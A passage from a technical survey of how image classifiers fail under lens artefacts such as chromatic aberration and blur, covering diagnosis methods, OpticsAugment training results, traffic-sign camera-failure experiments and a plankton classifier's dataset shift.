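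They also report that each edit mostly changed the intended attribute. But they measured this with CLIP, which had also guided the edits, so a flaw in CLIP could affect both the edits and the measurement without being noticed. When they repeated the age test with a different generator, one trained on labelled attributes, the planted bias again ranked first, but the other attributes scored lower than before. They think this generator separates attributes better. If so, some of ZOOM's smaller scores come from unintended changes.

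*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the user's list, so a developer doesn't have to suspect the right attribute in advance. Its program, UMO, searches for a change to the generator's input that makes the classifier fail on many images while CLIP still recognises the same object. UMO then compares that change with candidate words, which usually come from a language model. If $\Delta h$ is the resulting change in the vector CLIP computes for the image, and $\Delta t_i$ is the change in its vector for the text when attribute $i$ is added, a large product $\langle\Delta h,\Delta t_i\rangle$ means that the word fits the change. UMO can explain a failure only if the generator can produce the change and the candidate words include one that describes it.

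ZOOM and UMO are also poorly suited to finding blur. Both penalise edits that lower structural similarity, a score that falls when a picture loses contrast or fine detail. The penalty keeps a face recognisable as the same face, but it also steers the search away from the changes a poor lens makes.

A physical lens model is a better tool than an image generator for testing lens faults. The developer sets the strength in measurable units, such as wavelengths of defocus or pixels of displacement, and can match it to a particular camera. ZOOM measures the effect at whatever strength disturbs the classifier most, which may be far from anything that occurs in practice. Convolution with a blur kernel also does not redraw the scene, so the daisy keeps its position and its petals. Generators are still useful for testing other explanations, such as pose or background, because a lens model cannot turn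 the daisy round or move it to a different meadow.

The table lists what the researchers tested with each method:

| Method | Evidence | Properties tested |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-X | Correlation | Pose, background, brighter lighting, darker lighting and 12 other factors |
| Barlow | Correlation | Object parts, colours, shapes, surroundings |
| Attribute classifier | Changes under calculated pixel noise | Attributes of birds, animals and objects |
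| Ranked words | Difference between image sets | Style and colour words |
| ImageNet-E | Intervention | Background, size, position, direction |
| ZOOM | Intervention | Features of faces and animals |
| UMO | Intervention | Changes of content, such as an added smile |
| OpticsBench and LensCorruptions | Intervention | Simulated lens aberrations |

Only the last row concerns optical artefacts. The other seven methods deal with semantic attributes, which are properties of the scene and its objects, so their success is only indirect evidence that they would identify a lens fault. The traffic-sign heatmaps and the plankton diagnosis, which a later section covers, are more closely related to camera faults.

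### Objections and replies

The list of attributes may omit the artefact responsible for the failures. In the worked example, a list that included fringing but not blur led to the wrong cause, and a list with neither would have led to no cause. This is a serious problem for semantic attributes, because nobody can list everything that might vary in a photograph. It is less serious for lenses, because optics textbooks name fewer than a dozen common aberrations. A developer can also measure blur and colour displacement directly from the edges in a picture and add both to the list. Errors that remain common after that need another explanation.

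Even if the artefact is on the list, the detector may miss it. CLIP usually receives a small version of the photograph, and resizing narrows the fringes. Barlow's feature network is trained to ignore any change to the picture whose size, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, is at most 3. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a narrow fringe changes one colour value by 0.11 at 500 pixels along the edges of objects. The size of that change is $0.11\times\sqrt{500}\approx2.5$, which is within the limit. The network may therefore have learned to ignore faint fringes, and its features would then be of little use for finding them.

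False alarms also make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a detector, like that of Bernacki and Scherer, flags 96% of fringed photographs and 3% of the others, and a classifier's true error rates on these two groups are 45% and 17%. If 12% of the photographs have fringes, the error rate among flagged photographs is about 40%, close to the true 45%. If only 1% have fringes, most flagged photographs are false alarms and their error rate is about 24%, so the gap between flagged and unflagged photographs is about 7 points instead of the true 28. Before trusting a detector, a developer should add fringes of known width to clean photographs and find the width at which the detector starts to respond.

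Lens simulations, like generators, can change more of a picture than the developer intended. Saving a blurred picture as a JPEG compresses it again, and blurring near the border requires invented pixels, which affected some of Müller and colleagues' results. To account for such changes, the developer can use a sham edit like the one in ImageNet-E, running the photograph through the same program with a kernel that leaves the picture unchanged. The developer then counts only the loss beyond what the sham edit causes.

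An artefact can also change the heatmap without changing how the classifier works. LIME's segments follow colours and edges, so blurring a picture can move their boundaries, and the weights then refer to different patches. LIME also hides segments at random, so even two runs on the same picture give somewhat different weights. To account for both effects, a developer can reuse the sharp picture's segments for the blurred copy and run LIME several times on each version to measure how much the weights vary by chance. If the heatmaps for the two versions still differ by more than that, the blur has probably made the classifier rely on different parts of the picture.

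## Training on simulated lens artefacts

If a classifier fails on photographs with colour fringes, its developer can add fringes to the training pictures. A few lines of code can add them to any photograph, and a somewhat longer program can add the blur of a chosen aberration. Similarly, *SafeFix* (2025) repairs failures tied to semantic attributes by generating extra training pictures of the cases a classifier gets wrong.

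### Shifting and scaling the colour channels

The simplest augmentation moves the colour channels relative to one another. If $x$ and $y$ give a pixel's position measured from the centre of the picture, the altered picture is

$$g_c(x,y)=f_c\!\left(\frac{x-t_{c,x}}{S_c},\;\frac{y-t_{c,y}}{S_c}\right),$$

where $f_c$ is the original picture in colour channel $c$, $t_{c,x}$ and $t_{c,y}$ are the channel's shift in pixels, and $S_c$ is its magnification. A detail at distance $r$ from the centre moves outwards by $(S_c-1)\,r$ pixels, and the shift is added to that. Setting the red shift to $t_{c,x}=-1$ and leaving everything else alone gives the red and cyan rims of the earlier six-pixel example. To make a fringe one pixel wide at the side edge of a 224-pixel picture, where $r=112$, a program needs a magnification of about 1.009 in one channel.

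Developers can simulate chromatic aberration without writing their own code by using Albumentations, an open-source library of image augmentations. Its ChromaticAberration transform distorts the red and blue channels radially and leaves green unchanged, so the colour fringes widen towards the corners.

Scaling the colour channels suits a classifier that will receive whole photographs. Shifting them in a random direction is more realistic if it will receive small crops from near the edge of a large frame, because the displacement hardly varies across such a crop. If the training program also crops at random, it should scale the channels before cropping. Otherwise the fringes will point away from the centre of the crop instead of the centre of the lens.

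Shifting a colour channel by a fraction of a pixel also blurs it. To move a channel half a pixel to the left, linear interpolation replaces each value with the average of itself and its right neighbour, so the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. This softens the edge as well as moving it, and a fine pattern of 0, 1, 0, 1 would become a uniform 0.5. A developer who wants to train or test on displacement alone should use whole-pixel shifts.

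Shifting the colour channels cannot reproduce axial chromatic aberration, which blurs some colours more than others. Simulating it requires a separate blur kernel for each channel.

### An early camera pipeline for driving scenes

*Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) trains models on computer-generated street scenes for use on real ones. Rendered pictures usually have no camera artefacts, because they are made without a lens or sensor. The paper therefore adds five effects to them: chromatic aberration, blur, exposure, noise and colour temperature.

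*Sensor Transfer* (2018) describes the steps of what appears to be the same pipeline:

$$I_{\text{aug}}=f_{\text{colour}}\bigl(f_{\text{noise}}(f_{\text{exposure}}(f_{\text{blur}}(f_{\text{chrom}}(I))))\bigr)$$

The innermost function is applied first, so the order follows the light's path through the camera. Adding the noise before the blur, for example, would be wrong because the blur would then smooth the noise, and a lens cannot smooth noise that arises in the sensor behind it.

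The chromatic step has seven parameters: a horizontal and a vertical shift for each of the three channels, and one magnification for green relative to red and blue. Two of these are redundant for colour, because shifting all three channels together only moves the picture. *Sensor Transfer* presents the shifts as a model of lateral chromatic aberration and the green magnification as a model of longitudinal chromatic aberration. The "longitudinal" label is wrong by the usual definitions, because a difference in magnification between colours is also lateral chromatic aberration.

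Carlson and colleagues report that training on the altered pictures narrowed the gap between synthetic and real images in urban driving scenes. This is encouraging because the test involved real cameras. However, they used five effects together, so the result doesn't show how much the colour fringes contributed, and the task was object detection, not classification.

The two works also set the strengths of the effects differently. Carlson and colleagues vary them randomly, whereas *Sensor Transfer* trains a network to find settings that make synthetic pictures resemble a particular real dataset. Learning the settings makes sense when the developer already has pictures from the camera in question, but random variation is safer when the camera is unknown or may change.

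### How OpticsAugment alters a picture

OpticsAugment, the augmentation method that Müller and colleagues published together with OpticsBench, uses the blur kernels of the benchmark and so includes unequal blur between colours. It treats each picture in a training batch as follows:

1. Draw one kernel at random from a stack, with equal chances for all. A full stack holds all 40 OpticsBench kernels.
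2. Convolve the red, green and blue channels of the picture with the corresponding channels of the kernel.
3. Draw a number $p$ between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution.
4. Output $(1-p)$ times the original picture plus $p$ times the blurred one.
5. Normalise the result by subtracting the dataset's average pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, according to Müller and colleagues, training does not converge.

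The parameter $\alpha$ sets the shape of the beta distribution. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1, which makes every value of $p$ equally likely. The severity was 3, which presumably left eight kernels in the stack, one for each Zernike shape.

The six-pixel edge from the first section shows what the blending does. There the lens blurred only the red channel, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With $p=0.5$:

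| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, blurred | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, blended | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Green and blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dark red of the third pixel and the cyan tint of the fourth are half as strong as before. If the dataset had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, normalising would turn the blended red values into −2, −2, −1.5, 1.5, 2, 2. In the next epoch (pass through the training pictures), the program draws a new kernel and a new $p$, so the same photograph gets a different fringe. The number of pictures per epoch stays the same.

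Blending does not do quite what a weaker lens fault would do. Because convolution is linear, mixing the two pictures gives the same result as convolving once with a mixed kernel:

$$(1-p)\,f_c+p\,(k_c*f_c)=\bigl((1-p)\,\delta+p\,k_c\bigr)*f_c$$

Here $\delta$ is the kernel that leaves the image unchanged, with a weight of 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the mixed kernel is 0.125, 0.75, 0.125. Lowering $p$ therefore makes the blur fainter but not narrower, and the sharp original stays visible underneath. A real lens that is only slightly out of focus spreads the light over a smaller area instead.

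The difference matters most for fine detail. In the example, the red channel's blur completely removes the finest pattern that pixels can represent, but at $p=0.5$ half the contrast of that pattern survives. Since all values of $p$ are equally likely, only one training picture in ten has a $p$ above 0.9. In the other nine, at least a tenth of the sharp original remains, which a network could in principle use. A developer could avoid this by choosing among kernels of different widths and always using $p=1$, although Müller and colleagues do not report trying that.

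The extra computation is modest. Blurring a batch of 128 pictures on a graphics processor takes about 250 milliseconds, or 2 milliseconds per picture. For roughly 120,000 training pictures, this adds about four minutes to each epoch and six hours to a run of 90 epochs. The runs took about one day for the smaller networks and two for the larger ones. Blurring takes much longer on an ordinary processor, which can blur only a few pictures at a time.

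### Results on ImageNet-100

Müller and colleagues trained five networks on ImageNet-100 twice, once with OpticsAugment and once without, using the same settings and number of epochs. The baselines had no augmentation beyond, apparently, the usual random cropping and mirroring. The researchers then tested both versions on the benchmark's blurred pictures. The table gives the gain in accuracy at each severity, in percentage points, averaged over the four lens aberrations and the disc blur of ImageNet-C.

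| Network | Clean accuracy without / with | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | 77.4% / 75.6% | 17.4 | 24.5 | 29.6 | 22.3 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| DenseNet161 | 79.2% / 80.2% | 14.8 | 22.0 | 27.3 | 21.0 | 13.8 | 19.8 |
| ResNet101 | 82.6% / 80.6% | 10.0 | 16.2 | 21.2 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| MobileNet v3 large | 76.2% / 76.6% | 8.1 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
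| EfficientNet b0 | 78.0% / 78.2% | 8.5 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 10.1 |

These are large gains. At severity 3, ResNeXt50 went from 24.9% to 54.4%. The average over the five networks is 15.5 points. (The paper's introduction puts it at 18, which its own tables don't reproduce.)

The gains peak at severity 3, the strength used in training, partly because weaker blur leaves less accuracy to recover. A better comparison is the share of lost accuracy that each network recovers. For ResNeXt50, this share is about 60% at severities 1 to 3, but falls to 37% at severity 4 and 23% at severity 5. Training at one strength therefore worked quite well for weaker blur but much less well for stronger blur.

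ResNeXt50 gained the most from training with OpticsAugment, but ResNet101 was still more accurate afterwards because its baseline was 13 points higher. ResNet101 averaged 57.2% on the blurred pictures, and ResNeXt50 averaged 50.1%.

It is less clear why the two small networks gained only about 10 points. They have fewer weights to store features for both sharp and blurred pictures, which may fully explain the smaller gain. But a network short of capacity might also be expected to lose accuracy on clean pictures, and the small networks lost none, while ResNeXt50 and ResNet101 lost about 2 points. All five networks used standard settings, so better tuning might also change these results.

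Whether a loss of 2 points on clean pictures is worth accepting depends on how often blur occurs. ResNeXt50 loses 1.8 points on a clean picture and gains 17.4 on one blurred at severity 1. If a fraction $q$ of the pictures in use have that blur and the rest are clean, training with OpticsAugment pays off when

$$17.4\,q>1.8\,(1-q),$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 9%. For ResNet101, which loses more and gains less, the break-even point is about 17%. Blur over a whole photograph is usually milder than severity 1, so for whole photographs from a decent camera the gain could be much smaller than the table suggests.

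OpticsAugment also helps when added to a stronger training recipe. The earlier baselines were arguably weak, since almost nobody now trains a classifier with only cropping and mirroring. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Müller and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet50 for 300 epochs with three standard augmentations, namely CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another; mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels; and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits. This network scored 81.8% on clean pictures and 45.2% on OpticsBench. Adding OpticsAugment to the same recipe raised these scores to 83.3% and 75.4%.

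The 75.4% is surprisingly high, given that none of the five networks above exceeded 57.2%. Longer training exposes a network to each kernel more often. If this run also used kernels of severities 4 and 5, the network would have trained on every lens kernel in the test. The same supplement has a simpler comparison, in which a ResNet50 rose from 36.2% to 61.4% with augmentation, but it is harder to interpret because the baseline trained for 90 epochs and the augmented network for 120.

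Müller and colleagues tested the choice of severity only for object detection. They trained a detector on MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, once with kernels of severity 3 and once with severity 5. Training with the stronger kernels raised the detector's score on all four lens aberrations at severity 5, by 0.2 to 2.3 points out of 100, but lowered it at severity 1 by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The researchers conclude that a medium severity is a reasonable choice, which seems right for a camera whose faults are unknown.

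### Effects on other kinds of damage

OpticsAugment also helped with damage that has nothing to do with lenses. On the 19 corruptions of the ImageNet-C type, the five networks gained 5.3 points on average. For ResNeXt50 the gain was 6.8 points, and it was very uneven:

| Corruptions | Average gain for ResNeXt50, in points |
|---|---|
| Five kinds of blur | 13.5 |
| Four kinds of noise | 8.2 |
| Changed brightness | −2.8 |
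| Changed colour saturation | −2.6 |

The gains on other kinds of blur are unsurprising, but the gain on noise is more interesting because blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. A network trained on blurred pictures may rely less on the finest detail, which noise damages most. If so, the effect is not dependable, because ResNet101 gained only 1.4 points on the same four kinds of noise. The losses on brightness and saturation are only slightly larger than ResNeXt50's loss on clean pictures, so they may reflect the same general drop in accuracy.

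OpticsAugment made no clear difference against deliberate attacks, in which a program searches for tiny pixel changes that cause an error. On 1,000 pictures, three of the four networks did slightly better with OpticsAugment and one did slightly worse. All four misclassified more than 90% of the attacked pictures.

### Familiar kernels and unfamiliar ones

The same program generated the kernels for training and for the OpticsBench test, which limits what the gains show. At severity 3 the kernels are presumably identical, and at the other severities they have the same shapes with larger or smaller coefficients. The networks were therefore tested on new photographs with lens faults they had already seen. The experiment shows that a network can learn to cope with particular blurs, which is useful to someone who knows the lens in advance, but it is weaker evidence about lenses nobody has simulated.

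Two of the tests by Müller and colleagues come closer to that situation. One is disc blur, which they left out of training. The other is OpticsBenchRG, the variant with recoloured kernels. Averaging over all severities gives these gains in percentage points:

| Network | Four trained aberrations | Same aberrations, recoloured | Disc blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | 23.0 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| DenseNet161 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
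| ResNet101 | 16.2 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet b0 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| MobileNet v3 large | 11.2 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Average | 16.6 | 10.9 | 10.8 |

Every network improved on both kinds of unfamiliar blur, on average by about two thirds as much as on the aberrations used in training. The detector also improved on unfamiliar blur, but by a smaller share of its gain in training conditions. Its score rose by 7.6 points on the four aberrations used in training and by only 2.6 on disc blur.

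The recoloured kernels are relevant to chromatic aberration. Without OpticsAugment, ResNeXt50 scored about the same on the original kernels (28.4%) as on the recoloured ones (29.0%). With OpticsAugment, it reached 51.3% on the original kernels but only 42.9% on the recoloured ones. Since the recoloured set was no harder to begin with, the 8-point gap arose in training. The network seems to have adapted partly to the colours of the blur and not only to its shape, although it may have adapted to the sharpness of each channel rather than to the fringes themselves. The gap was close to zero for EfficientNet b0, so not all networks do this. Still, a developer who trains on fringes from one lens may not get the full benefit with another.

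Disc blur is also a fairly easy test, because Müller and colleagues matched the size of their kernels to it at each severity level. It differed from those kernels in shape and colour, but not in size. A blur half or twice as wide could give a different result.

### What a held-out test would need

A held-out artefact is one that a developer uses in testing and keeps out of the augmentation. To measure how well training on other artefacts prepares a network for it, the developer has to train three versions of the network: one with no lens augmentation, one with every artefact except the held-out one, and one with all of them. On pictures with the held-out artefact $c$, let their accuracies be $A_{\text{none}}$, $A_{\text{others}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

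$$T_c=\frac{A_{\text{others}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{none}}}.$$

In an invented example, with accuracies of 28%, 42% and 51%, $T_c$ is 14/23, or about 0.6. A value near 1 would mean that simulating this artefact adds nothing, and a value near 0 would mean that nothing else can replace it. The two thirds in the table above compares gains on different artefacts, so it only approximates $T_c$ and could be too low or too high. Nobody knows how much the networks would have gained on disc blur if it had been part of the training.

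The main difficulty in testing a network on an unseen artefact is keeping all forms of that artefact out of training. The kernels for horizontal and vertical coma are rotated copies of each other, so a network trained on one has in effect been trained on the other, and the developer should leave out both, at all severities. Even then, the network would still be trained on the baseline lens's chromatic aberration, because all kernels in OpticsBench share that lens, including those for astigmatism and trefoil. A test of chromatic aberration therefore has to change the baseline as well, for instance by swapping the defocus coefficients of red and blue.

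Another option is to train on grey blur, using the averaged kernel $\bar k$ described earlier, and test on coloured blur. If a network trained on $\bar k$ did as well on this test as one trained on the separate kernels, developers could ignore colour in their augmentation. The results with recoloured kernels make this seem unlikely for large networks, but the experiment would need few resources.

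The OpticsBench kernels omit the tilts that cause lateral chromatic aberration, so this aberration can serve as a held-out test. A developer could test a network trained with OpticsAugment on pictures with shifted colour channels. If it did no better than its baseline, the developer could add the channel shifts from the beginning of this section to the augmentation, which takes one extra line of code before the convolution.

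LensCorruptions would also make a good test set, but none of the 12 pre-trained classifiers that Müller and colleagues tested on it had been trained with OpticsAugment. Such a test should also repeat each training run with several random seeds. A difference of 20 points between single runs with and without augmentation is convincing, but the difference between $A_{\text{others}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ may be only a few points, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by a point or so by chance.

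## Two classifiers diagnosed and repaired: traffic signs and plankton

A camera in use can also ice over, collect dirt or lose pixels, so a developer has to decide which faults are worth simulating. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 faults, including chromatic aberration, for traffic sign classifiers. A Swiss group that monitors lake plankton started instead with a classifier that did worse in use than in testing, and had to find out which property of the images was responsible.

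### Thirteen camera failures

The traffic-sign list comes from a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering procedure for working out how each part of a device can fail and what the consequences would be. Chromatic aberration is on the list as a failure of the image processor, because colour fringes appear in the image file if the processor stops correcting them.

| Failure | How the researchers simulated it | Settings |
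|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Overlaid pictures of dirt | 36 |
| Broken lens | Overlaid pictures of scratches and cracks | 15 |
| Blur | Applied a standard blur filter | 11 |
| No noise reduction | Added speckle noise | 9 |
| Wrong brightness | Darkened or brightened the picture | 8 |
| Black pixels | Turned lines or scattered pixels black | 6 |
| Rain | Overlaid pictures of drops | 5 |
| Ice | Overlaid pictures of ice | 4 |
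| Banding | Blended in stripes | 3 |
| Condensation | Overlaid pictures of condensation | 3 |
| No colour filter | Converted the picture to greyscale | 1 |
| No demosaicing | Recreated the mosaic of red, green and blue pixels | 1 |
| No correction of chromatic aberration | Applied an open-source fringe and blur filter | 1 |

That makes 103 settings. The list has no entry for flare, and it puts every kind of lens blur under one heading.

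Atif and colleagues ran the chromatic aberration filter at a single strength, which they do not report. They describe halos at the edges and corners of the picture, with blurred outer edges, so the fringes were presumably weakest in the middle. Because each picture shows one sign, much of the fringing probably fell on the sign's rim or the background. With a real lens, a sign near the corner of the frame would have fringes all over.

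The classification task was fairly easy. The researchers used three public collections of sign pictures, the German GTSRB, the Belgian BelgiumTSC and the Italian DITS, and sorted the signs by colour, shape and content into nine broad categories, such as blue rectangular signs. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, from 2012, and the newer InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2) and trained each one further on each collection in two ways. They trained the regular classifier on clean pictures with ordinary random scaling and shifting, and the augmented classifier on the clean pictures and altered copies, without scaling or shifting. Both kinds trained for ten epochs.

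### Accuracy before and after augmentation

Atif's doctoral thesis reports the same experiments and gives the following accuracies for the regular and augmented classifiers. Each figure is the accuracy of the best of the three networks, at the most harmful setting if the failure has several.

| Test pictures | German signs | Belgian signs | Italian signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4% → 100% | 99.7% → 99.9% | 96.0% → 99.2% |
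| Chromatic aberration | 99.3% → 100% | 99.6% → 99.8% | 94.9% → 99.2% |
| Blur | 94.6% → 99.6% | 86.2% → 99.7% | 78.0% → 97.5% |
| No colour filter | 86.1% → 100% | 59.8% → 98.6% | 81.2% → 98.2% |
| Ice | 72.9% → 100% | 60.3% → 97.6% | 36.2% → 89.4% |
| Noise | 41.9% → 99.9% | 22.8% → 85.9% | 31.7% → 64.9% |
| Brightness | 59.2% → 99.0% | 32.4% → 66.8% | 35.9% → 45.8% |

Chromatic aberration did almost no harm. It added two or three errors among the 12,570 German test signs, two among the 2,505 Belgian ones and 13 among the 1,159 Italian ones. The 13 extra Italian errors are hard to interpret because the researchers do not report how many answers changed in each direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation if 13 answers became wrong and none became right, but a reasonable one if 40 became wrong and 27 became right.

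Every other failure, at its worst setting, did more damage than the fringe on all three collections. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fringe had only one setting, while the dirt result is the worst of 36 kinds. A stronger fringe might have done more harm. In the greyscale row, removing all colour lowered the score on the Belgian signs by 40 points, so the networks clearly relied on colour. The fringe probably had a small effect because it changes colours only near edges and leaves the large red and blue areas of a sign as they were.

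After augmentation, the networks classified fringed signs about as well as clean ones, though fringing had reduced accuracy only slightly to begin with. The gains on ice and noise were far larger. On Italian signs at the worst brightness setting, however, accuracy rose only from 35.9% to 45.8%. The brightest pictures were almost white, and augmentation can't help a network classify a sign that is no longer visible.

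### Adding one failure at a time

To find out which altered pictures helped, the researchers trained MobileNetV2 on the Italian signs 13 more times, each time with the clean pictures and those altered to show a single failure. For 12 of the 13 failures, accuracy rose most when the training pictures showed the same failure as the test pictures. The exception was condensation, where training on broken-lens pictures did better by 0.2 points. Dirty training pictures raised accuracy on dirty test pictures from 74% to 96%, and icy ones raised accuracy on icy test pictures from 30% to about 85%. Only noisy training pictures improved accuracy on noisy test pictures.

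For chromatic aberration, the matching pictures won by only 0.1 points, or about one sign:

| Altered pictures added in training | Clean signs | Fringed signs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.7% | 1.3 |
| Chromatic aberration | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4 |
| Dirt | 99.0% | 97.4% | 1.6 |
| Broken lens | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2.9 |
| All 13 failures | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |

Training with fringed pictures raised accuracy by 2.8 points on fringed signs and by 1.9 points on clean ones, so about two thirds of the gain on fringed signs was not specific to fringes. The other 0.9 points may be, because the accuracy gap between clean and fringed signs narrowed with fringed training pictures and widened with dirty or scratched ones. But 0.9 points is about ten signs, and each result comes from one training run.

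Training on pictures with colour fringes did not help with blur. It raised accuracy on greyscale signs by 9.3 points, but this gain does not seem specific to colour, since training on pictures with black pixels or stripes raised the same accuracy by 9.1 points.

Training on pictures of a broken lens gave the best result on clean signs, and training on pictures of dirt came second. Atif suggests that scratches and dirt in the training pictures might improve classification in general, but the regular network may simply have needed longer training. Broken lenses and dirt have the most settings, so they gave the largest training sets. If the researchers used every setting, the set with broken-lens pictures was 16 times as large as the clean one and the set with dirt 37 times, so in ten epochs the network made 16 or 37 times as many weight updates. Blur had the third largest set, 12 times the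 clean one, and gave the third largest gain. Greyscale, chromatic aberration and missing demosaicing have little in common, and each only doubled the set, yet all three raised clean accuracy by 1.8 to 2.4 points. Noise doesn't fit this pattern, because it made the set ten times as large but added only 0.2 points, perhaps because heavy noise hides most of what a network could learn from the extra pictures.

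The same doubt applies to the fully augmented classifiers. With all 103 settings, their training set would be 104 times as large as the clean one. According to the thesis, they were trained on only half of it, which would still be 52 times as large. A fair comparison would give the regular classifier the same number of updates on clean pictures, with the same choice about scaling and shifting. Until someone runs that comparison, the improvement on clean signs is not good evidence that training on camera failures helps a classifier with pictures from working cameras.

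The large gains on altered signs are much harder to attribute to training time alone, since training on a failure almost always gave the largest gain against that same failure. As with OpticsAugment, however, the networks were tested on the failures they had trained on. The test signs were new, but the failures had the same 103 settings, including the same 36 pictures of dirt. The chromatic aberration filter also had the same strength in training and testing, so the results don't show how the augmented networks would handle stronger fringes or those of an actual lens.

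### Heatmaps of four signs

Atif and colleagues used LIME, which hides segments of a picture and fits a weight to each one, to investigate why augmentation helped on clean signs. They show heatmaps for four Italian signs that the regular MobileNetV2 misclassified and the augmented one classified correctly. Many parts of the picture had small weights for the regular network, around $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, while a few parts had larger weights for the augmented network, around $10^{-5}$. They conclude that relying on a few strong features made the augmented network more accurate.

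These heatmaps cannot show that chromatic aberration was a cause, because a heatmap does not show which image property affected the network. The four pictures also had no added colour fringes, although according to the thesis some were already blurred in the original collection. The augmented network had trained on all 13 failures together, so any of them could have changed its heatmaps.

The more general conclusion about strong features is doubtful too. The researchers picked signs that one network got wrong and the other got right, so the heatmaps may show how failure differs from success in any network. Heatmaps of signs that both networks got right would avoid this problem. The weights are also strangely small. If the score is a probability between 0 and 1, even a hundred segments with weights of $10^{-5}$ would together add only 0.001 to it. Unless the software rescaled the weights,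 the fitted formula explains almost nothing about either network's answers.

In an earlier experiment in Atif's thesis, with the same failures but no augmentation, AlexNet often did better than InceptionV3. The heatmaps showed influential parts scattered across the sign for AlexNet and a few strong ones close together for InceptionV3. Atif reasons that a scratch can easily cover the parts that matter if they lie close together. This is plausible, but it conflicts with the next chapter, where Atif treats having a few strong features as a strength.

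The accuracy figures are much better evidence about causes, because they compare the same pictures with and without added fringes. This filter made the best regular network misclassify about one more Italian sign in every 90.

### Several frames, or no answer

A car's camera photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, so another remedy is to combine the classifier's answers from several frames. Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, tested this on short sequences of frames with the same 13 failures and found that it made classification considerably more robust. In the version described in the thesis, a second, simpler classifier receives the network's scores for three frames and decides on the sign. Chromatic aberration then caused no errors on any of the three collections, even without augmentation. On the Italian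 signs, the worst ice still caused a 41-point drop, presumably because the ice covers the same part of every frame.

Atif also trained a detector to reject pictures that the augmented network was likely to get wrong. On a mixture of clean and altered Italian signs, the augmented MobileNetV2 was right 96.2% of the time. One detector rejected 4.2% of the pictures, and accuracy on the rest was 98.2%. By these figures, the network would have classified about half of the rejected pictures correctly. A carmaker would have to weigh these lost correct answers against the errors avoided, and decide what the car should do when the detector rejects a picture.

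### A plankton classifier that did worse in use

Eawag, a Swiss research institute, photographs plankton in the lake Greifensee with a camera three metres below the surface. Software cuts each object out of the picture, and a classifier assigns it to one of 35 classes. Most of the classes are kinds of zooplankton, but others include dirt, fish and unidentifiable objects. Biologists use the counts to track the populations in the lake.

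In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) set aside a random 15% of their 29,499 labelled images as a test set. A MobileNet, one of the smaller networks they tried, classified 92% of these correctly. They then labelled up to 1,000 images from each of ten other days, and its accuracy on those was only 77%.

The same camera took all the images, at the same depth and place. The ten days fell in a two-year gap in the labelled images. Ageing equipment is an unlikely explanation because the training set included images from both before and after the gap. The researchers also avoided days with algal blooms. The problem probably didn't show up in the random test set because the test images came from the same days as the training images.

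### Looking for the cause

Chen and colleagues first checked whether images from the ten days were more often cropped or blurred than those in the labelled collection. To detect organisms cut off by the edge of the camera's view, they counted the non-black pixels along each image's border, since the background is normally black. To measure blur, they used the Laplacian, a filter that responds strongly where brightness changes abruptly, and averaged its absolute value over each image. Both measures had similar distributions in the two sets, so they ruled out cropping and blur as the main causes.

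This is more convincing for cropping than for blur. The average Laplacian also depends on how much of the image is black and how much texture the organism has. Because the comparison pools all classes, it would not show if one kind of organism became blurrier while another became sharper.

The next candidate was the mix of classes, which changes with the seasons. If $r(y)$ is the share of class $y$ that the classifier recognises in the original test set, and $P_{\text{new}}(y)$ is that class's share of the new images, then a change in the mix alone would give an accuracy of

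$$A_{\text{exp}}=\sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y)\,r(y).$$

In an invented example, a classifier recognises 95% of one class and 60% of the other. If the easy class makes up 90% of the test set, accuracy is 91.5%. On a day with equal numbers of both, the changed mix alone should lower accuracy to 77.5%. A measured accuracy below that would mean that the classifier has also become worse at recognising the organisms.

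On the plankton images, measured accuracy was consistently below $A_{\text{exp}}$, by about as much as the total drop in accuracy. The main problem was that organisms of the same class looked different, although the mix of classes also changed.

To find out how they differed, the researchers described every image by 67 numbers, covering size, shape, orientation, colour, brightness, blur and noise. For each number $f$ they compared its distribution in the training images with that on the new days, using the Hellinger distance

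$$D_f=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of training images and new images whose value falls in the $i$-th interval. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If half the training images were "colourful" and half "pale", for example, and 90% of a new day's images were colourful, it would be 0.32.

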